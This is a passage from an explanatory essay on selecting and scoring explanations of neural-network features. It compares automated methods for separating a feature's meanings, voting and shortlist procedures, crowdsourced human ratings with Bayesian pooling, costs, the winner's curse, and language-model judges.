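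Explanations of a feature are a harder case than the football teams, which were clearly distinct. The same people tend to approve two wordings of one meaning. Voters who notice only one meaning also break the independence assumption, because someone who approves "dice" is then less likely to approve "poetry".

### Software that separates meanings

Automated systems can look for several meanings before anyone votes. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-4o writes broad explanations of a neuron's top examples and splits them into single conditions. Software groups similar conditions and keeps one from each group. GPT-4o then rewrites each remaining condition up to five times, trying to improve its simulation score.

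They tested 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three language models. The system found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Rewriting raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in one Llama layer. The baseline was the same system without rewriting, so these figures don't show whether separating the meanings helped.

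The counts may also be too high. An earlier method explained one Llama neuron as responding to the names of certain US cities. NeuronScope gave it three explanations: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. Rolla is a university town in Missouri, so these look more like narrow and broad versions of one idea than three unrelated meanings.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) groups the texts instead of the explanations. PRISM collects 1,000 texts with high activations, divides them into five clusters by meaning, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro explain each cluster. For one GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had marked as possibly having only one meaning, the explanations mentioned quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

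To score an explanation, the researchers had a language model write texts that fit it. The score is the chance that the feature activates more strongly on one of these texts than on a control text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows OpenAI's explanations for GPT-2 XL and Gur-Arieh and colleagues' for the other models:

| Features | Best of PRISM's five | Average of PRISM's five | Single explanation |
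|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small autoencoder features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope autoencoder features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The first column makes PRISM look better than it is, because the best of five attempts will usually beat a single attempt. When the researchers paired GPT-2 XL neurons with explanations that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's real explanations. A site that displays all five needs each one to be right, so the average is more relevant. PRISM's average was about the same as the single explanation's score for GPT-2 XL and lower for the other three.

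PRISM always produces five explanations, even for a feature with one meaning, so it measures how similar they are and treats low similarity as a sign that the feature has several meanings. One of the paper's co-authors rated six examples without seeing the machine's explanations. The ratings correlated closely with this measure, but with one rater and six examples, this is just a first check.

### Weighted combinations

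A list of meanings doesn't show how strongly the feature responds to each. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, explain image neurons with weighted sums, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". The predicted activation on image $x$ is

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of concept $c_i$ and $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the concept appears in the image. If the concepts are clearly visible, the prediction is 3 for a dog, 2 for a cat and 5 for both. "Dog or cat" makes the same prediction for all three images.

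The weights help when one meaning activates a neuron less strongly than another. One neuron in Oikarinen and Weng's study responded most strongly to snow and skiing and less strongly to dogs. Methods based on top examples found only the snow. Across neurons in the same layer, weighted explanations correlated with the activations at 0.38 on average, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. Part of this gain may come from length, because a weighted explanation could include up to ten concepts and the earlier methods gave one.

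Few voters could say whether the weight for "dog" should be 3 or 2.5. A site could instead let people choose the concepts and have software fit the weights to the activations. If a popular explanation then got a weight near zero, that would be a reason to doubt it.

### Two meanings or one dispute

To tell whether voters are describing different meanings or disagreeing about one, a site can divide the activating texts into clusters and test each explanation on each cluster. Suppose "games of chance" is also a candidate for the dice and poetry feature, and the explanations correctly predict activation on these shares of the texts:

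| Explanation | Dice cluster | Poetry cluster |
|---|---|---|
| "dice" | 95% | 2% |
| "games of chance" | 90% | 1% |
| "poetry" | 3% | 90% |

"Dice" and "poetry" cover different clusters, so both can be right. "Dice" and "games of chance" are competing explanations of the same cluster, and a text about roulette would help decide between them. The site can hold a separate single-winner vote for each cluster, showing voters only that cluster's texts and some inactive ones. The inactive texts rule out explanations like "words", which would score 100% in both columns. However, two votes need about twice as many ballots as one.

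The clusters can be wrong. *PURE* (2024) divided each image neuron's top examples into two clusters, which worked poorly for a neuron with three meanings. Clustering by topic can also separate texts that activate a feature for the same reason. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) reduces this problem by multiplying each text's representation by the neuron's input weights before comparing texts, so the comparison depends on the information the neuron uses.

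A site should also check whether one simpler explanation covers several clusters. For example, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out that a feature that matches both "yellow head" and "yellow throat" may just represent "yellow".

A feature that activates on "bank" in texts about money and about rivers may also look polysemantic when it simply responds to the word. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) found that 18% to 36% of the autoencoder features active on words with two senses didn't distinguish between them. One GPT-2 feature responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell", and activated on 47.5% of all inputs. Its explanation on Neuronpedia was "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale".

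The site could test the "bank" feature on texts that mention a lender or a riverside without using the word "bank". If the feature activates on both kinds, it probably has two meanings. If it activates on neither, "the word 'bank'" is the better explanation.

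## Shortlisting by vote and deciding by test

The texts that separate two meanings can also decide an ordinary contest between explanations, so voters don't have to make the final choice. In a two-stage procedure, voters narrow the candidates to a shortlist of $k$ explanations, and the site displays the one with the best accuracy score. Voters then only have to keep the best explanation in the top $k$, which is easier than ranking it first.

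Suppose five people vote on three candidates, and each picks the correct one with probability 50% and the others with probabilities 30% and 20%. Under plurality with random tie-breaks, the correct candidate wins 61% of the time but finishes in the top two 88% of the time. If the test then picks the better of the two finalists 85% of the time, regardless of the votes, the whole procedure finds the correct candidate about 75% of the time (0.88 × 0.85). A longer shortlist is more likely to include the best candidate, but it requires more testing and creates more chances to pick a wrong one.

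In the 21-voter cat election, plurality and approval voting both elected "the word 'cat'" and put "'cat' after a color" second. A shortlist of two would have kept the right explanation, and testing the feature on a few sentences that mention cats without naming a color would have identified it.

Near-duplicates can still fill the shortlist and keep out the correct explanation. If 16 of the 17 people who approved "the word 'cat'" also approved "any mention of 'cat'", those two would take both places, and the correct explanation, with 14 approvals, would be left out. The site should merge duplicates first. It could also use the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which would choose one explanation of each kind here. One person's mistake can sway that rule, but this matters less on a shortlist, where the mistake adds only one test.

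### Voting on RNA designs

EteRNA, the game in which players design RNA molecules, used this procedure because its laboratory couldn't make every design. Each player named up to $k$ favorites, and the laboratory made the $k$ designs with the most votes to see which folded well. Procaccia and colleagues point out that the biochemists would use only one design for each molecule. The vote therefore succeeded if the shortlist included at least one great design, however bad the others were.

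The players also learned from the laboratory results. According to Carnegie Mellon University (2014), most players started without tactical insight into RNA and relied on visual patterns, which they turned into design rules. Not all of the rules seemed to make scientific sense at first, but people who followed them did better. A site for explanations could teach its voters too, by showing them the test results after voting closes. They would soon see how often a broad explanation fails on near misses.

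This is better evidence for testing than for voting. It doesn't show how often players left the best design off the shortlist, because nobody knows how the untested designs would have folded. A site that collects explanations could measure how often its voters make this mistake by occasionally scoring a random candidate that missed the shortlist.

The laboratory's capacity also grew, from 30 designs a month at first to a thousand a month by January 2014. The vote matters less when more designs can be shortlisted for testing.

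### The best shortlist in theory

Procaccia and colleagues worked out which candidates to test under Condorcet's error model, in which every voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability $p$. Only one candidate can be the best, so the chance that a shortlist $S$ includes it is a simple sum:

$$P(\text{best candidate in } S \mid \text{ballots}) = \sum_{c \in S} P(c \text{ is best} \mid \text{ballots})$$

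The optimal shortlist is therefore the $k$ candidates with the highest individual chances of being best. These aren't always the top $k$ in the Kemeny ranking. Computing the chances is NP-hard in general, but easy with only five explanations.

When $p$ is close enough to one half, the $k$ candidates with the highest Borda scores are an optimal shortlist, for the same reason that Borda is then the best way to pick a single winner. A similar result holds for the candidates with the most wins when voters compare two candidates at a time and every pair gets the same number of comparisons.

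The proof applies only when votes are almost completely random. With ten voters and five candidates, it requires $(1-p)/p$ to be within $2^{-100}$ of 1. The argument for Borda at realistic noise levels therefore rests on simulations.

Procaccia and colleagues simulated ten voters and ten candidates with $p$ at 0.55 and 0.6, and 100 voters and 20 candidates with $p$ at 0.505. They ran each setting 10,000 times and compared Borda with plurality, Kemeny, $k$-approval (EteRNA's rule) and two rules based on head-to-head results. At 0.55, Borda's shortlist included the best candidate much more often than the other rules' shortlists did, and it did almost as well as the estimated optimum. At 0.6 the margin was smaller because most of the rules were very accurate. They concluded that EteRNA could benefit significantly from switching to Borda, using partial rankings or pairwise comparisons because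 players couldn't rank every design.

The simulated voters followed the same error model as the theory, which favors Borda. When Mao and colleagues tested voting rules on real people's rankings of dots and puzzles, Borda was among the worst at finding the top item. Their experiment judged the rules by their single winners, so it doesn't show which rule makes the best shortlist, but it is a reason not to rely on the simulations alone.

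### Asking people whether an explanation fits

People can do both the voting and the testing, as they did in the crowdsourcing study of image neurons. Raters on Mechanical Turk checked 15 images at a time against one explanation. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the study, revises several of the 2025 figures.

Scoring each explanation separately avoids some of the main problems with voting. Near-duplicates can't split votes, and a broad explanation such as "animals" loses accuracy whenever raters mark a dog in an image that doesn't activate the neuron.

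The dataset has 50,000 images, too many for people to label for every explanation. A small random sample takes little work to label, but if the explanation is "lizard", the sample may not include any lizards.

The researchers solved this by showing raters the most informative images more often. The correlation between a neuron's activations and the labels is the average of $\bar a_i \bar c_i$ over all $N$ images. Here $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$ and $\bar c_i$ is the label (1 if the image fits the explanation, 0 if not), both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Images for which this product is large, positive or negative, affect the result most. Nobody knows the labels in advance, so the SigLIP model supplies a guess $\hat c_i$, rescaled in the same way. The chance of drawing image $i$ is

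$$q_i = 0.8\,\frac{|\bar a_i \hat c_i|}{\sum_j |\bar a_j \hat c_j|} + 0.2\,\frac{1}{N}$$

The second term gives every image some chance of appearing, even if SigLIP is wrong about it. To correct for the uneven sampling, the researchers weight each image by $1/(Nq_i)$, so an image that is ten times as likely to appear as in a uniform sample counts a tenth as much.

Oikarinen and colleagues found that this method needs about 13 times fewer images than uniform sampling, while the 2025 version reported about 30 times fewer. The gain depends on how well SigLIP recognizes the concept. For the concepts it recognized best, a sample of 180 images gave an average error of 9% of the true correlation, compared with 68% for uniform sampling. For concepts it recognized hardly better than chance, the method did no worse than uniform sampling on average, with an error of about 27% for both.

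### Pooling the raters' answers

Raters were wrong about 23% of the time. The 2025 version's estimate of 13% came from five neurons, while the new one comes from ten, with 600 images each and nine raters per image. The higher error rate matters for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 1% of images and all three raters mark it in an image, the chance that it is there is only 27%, instead of the 75% implied by the lower error rate.

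The error rate also matters when the researchers pool the answers with Bayes' rule. Suppose $y$ of $m$ raters mark an image, each rater errs with probability $\eta$, and the concept had probability $\pi$ of being there before anyone looked. The rule gives

$$P(\text{present}) = \frac{\pi(1-\eta)^{y}\eta^{m-y}}{\pi(1-\eta)^{y}\eta^{m-y} + (1-\pi)\eta^{y}(1-\eta)^{m-y}}$$

If two of three raters mark an image, the study's three pooling methods record quite different values:

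| Method | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.67 |
| Majority vote | 1 |
| Bayes, starting from 5% for every image | 0.15 |
| Bayes, if SigLIP's estimate is 1% | 0.03 |
| Bayes, if SigLIP's estimate is 60% | 0.83 |

In simulations with the 23% error rate, Bayes' rule with SigLIP's estimates had the lowest error. The best of the simpler methods needed two to ten times as many raters to reach the same accuracy. A version with a separate error rate for each combination of image and concept did slightly worse, possibly because even nine ratings are too few to estimate each rate.

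Together, this pooling and the better choice of images reduced the cost of reaching a given accuracy about 40-fold. Pooling alone needed 25 times as many ratings as the two combined to reach the same error.

Better raters would also help. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the Mechanical Turk workers scored 0.40 on the ten test neurons, while three of the paper's authors scored 0.77. In the main study, where some explanations were unclear, the workers scored only 0.19 for one image model and 0.27 for the other. Workers without specialist knowledge may also favor simple explanations over more accurate technical ones.

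### Which explanations did best

The main study used 180 images per neuron and three raters per image. The five methods it compared were each limited to a single concept or description:

- **Linear Explanations** fits concepts to the neuron's whole range of activations.
- **CLIP-Dissect** matches the activations to phrases, using a model trained on images and text.
- **INVERT** looks for the category labels that best separate high activations from low ones.
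- **Describe-and-Dissect** has language models describe the top examples.
- **MAIA** is a language-model agent that can also create and edit images to test its ideas.

The table shows the average correlation over the two image models, according to how the researchers pooled the ratings:

| Method | Majority vote | Bayes, 5% for every image | Bayes with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.121 | 0.114 | 0.213 |
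| CLIP-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| INVERT | 0.087 | 0.081 | 0.132 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.090 | 0.085 | 0.104 |
| MAIA | 0.078 | 0.072 | 0.112 |

The top two stay the same in every column, but the order of the other three varies. The lead of Linear Explanations over CLIP-Dissect is statistically significant for both image models when the pooling uses SigLIP, but for neither when Bayes' rule starts from 5% for every image.

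A separate check without human ratings gave a similar result. The researchers used the explanations from four of the methods to find neurons that could recognize new categories of image. Those from Linear Explanations led to the best neurons on all three sets of categories, though by only 0.001 on one set.

All the scores are low. *Beyond Top Activations* suggests that Linear Explanations did best because it was the only method designed to explain all activations, including weak ones. The two methods based on language models focused on top examples and often produced explanations that were too specific.

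### What votes and tests cost

The human test cost $2.16 per explanation, for 540 ratings at 0.4 cents each. The 2025 version cost $0.72. Reaching the same accuracy with uniform sampling and majority voting would have cost about $90.

Workers earned five cents for a task that took about 15 seconds, and Mechanical Turk charged another cent. At that rate, a vote on a feature would cost 24 cents if it took a minute. That happens to be what Neuronpedia paid for one accuracy score in 2023. For a feature with five explanations, the costs compare as follows:

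| Procedure | Per explanation | Five explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ten paid votes on the feature | | $2.40 |
| Human test | $2.16 | $10.80 |
| Simulation on Neuronpedia in 2023 | $0.24 | $1.20 |
| Simulation with a Llama model | $0.036 | $0.18 |
| Detection with a Llama model | $0.006 | $0.03 |

The last two rows use the prices in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, which are probably out of date. Detection is cheaper partly because, as EleutherAI explains, it uses fewer tokens and works with smaller models. A human test of a language model's features would cost more than the table shows, because reading takes longer than looking at pictures. If 15 short texts took two minutes, the same number of ratings would cost about $17 per explanation.

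When people run the test, a shortlist can save money. Ten votes and a human test of two finalists cost $6.72, compared with $10.80 to test all five. When a language model runs the test, scoring all five explanations costs less than a single paid vote. Volunteers' votes are free but scarce, as the Neuronpedia game showed.

When tests cost little to run, it therefore makes sense to reverse the order, so that a model scores every candidate and people judge only those near the top. Oikarinen and colleagues did this for explanation methods rather than individual explanations, using SigLIP to choose the five most promising methods and then paying people to compare them.

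For image neurons, SigLIP alone gave an error only about 15% higher than the human study, and was about as accurate as 800 human ratings pooled without it. The researchers suggest using SigLIP alone if a site can afford fewer than about 100 ratings per explanation (40 cents at their prices). Between 100 and 1,000 ratings, combining SigLIP with human ratings works best, and above 1,000, human ratings alone do better. These thresholds could be quite different for text.

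### The winner's curse

Every score includes some luck, and the explanation with the highest score is likely to have had more good luck than most. If the site reports the same score it used to choose the winner, that score will usually be too high. Economists call this the winner's curse.

Suppose several explanations all have a true score of 0.50, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the highest measured score is:

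| Candidates | Average winning score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.58 |

A feature with ten explanations would therefore seem better understood than a feature with one, although the explanations are equally good. The Neuronpedia game had the same weakness, and some of its players' record scores were probably due to luck.

The solution is to choose the winner on one set of texts and report its score on another. This adds little work because only the winner needs the second test. The new score is accurate on average, but it doesn't correct a wrong choice. If the site switches to the runner-up because the winner's new score is disappointing, the second set has become part of the selection, and the runner-up needs to be scored on a third set.

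A site therefore needs separate sets of texts for writing, choosing and reporting. It should keep the last two sets private so that contributors can't tailor their wording to them. Some of the texts in these two sets should come from a different source, as with the texts that voters see.

### Language models as judges of pairs

Language models can also choose between explanations directly. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, used this method to test explanations of 150 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Their system, ROTATE, explains a neuron from its weights, which it splits into parts that each correspond to a small group of words.

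The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read a text that activated the neuron and picked which of two explanations accounted for it better. Models can favor whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked twice, with the order reversed, and recorded a tie unless both answers agreed. They used different texts for judging than for writing the explanations, and also tested on a second text collection.

ROTATE was compared with an earlier two-stage system, in which a language model wrote several candidate explanations from top examples and a simulator scored them. ROTATE won 63% to 69% of the comparisons with that system on texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation. The two systems also wrote their explanations differently, so this doesn't show that the earlier one chose badly among its candidates. ROTATE nearly tied with another system, which used both top examples and the neuron's weights,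 on the top 100 texts from the main collection but did better on weaker activations, so the choice of texts can decide which explanation looks better.

Every text in these comparisons activated the neuron, so the method is a weak check on explanations that are too broad. A site could add inactive texts, but it would still rely on one model's judgment. It should therefore compare the results with accuracy scores on some features.

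### What votes still add

Accuracy scores measure how well an explanation predicts, so a phrase that nobody wants to read can still score well. In automated scoring with SigLIP on one image model, Linear Explanations had an average correlation of 0.24 when limited to one concept and 0.38 when it could combine several, using between four and five on average. A site that always displayed the highest-scoring explanation would tend to display long ones, but voters can judge whether the added accuracy is worth the extra words.

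They can also choose between explanations whose scores are too close to tell apart. At the budget of the main human study, the expected error was about 20% of the correlation, so a true value of 0.20 would typically be measured about 0.04 too high or too low. A difference of 0.02 between two explanations would therefore mean little, although testing both on the same images should make the comparison more precise than the separate scores.

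A site could therefore let people vote only among explanations that score within 0.02 of the best, and ask "Which of these is clearest?" Whichever they choose, the measured loss of accuracy can't exceed 0.02. The site should set this margin in advance, based on how much scores change when it repeats the test with new texts.

This is also an easier question for a crowd. Voters can choose between "'cat' after a color" and "a color followed by 'cat'" by picking the phrase they find easier to understand, without having to discover anything about the feature.
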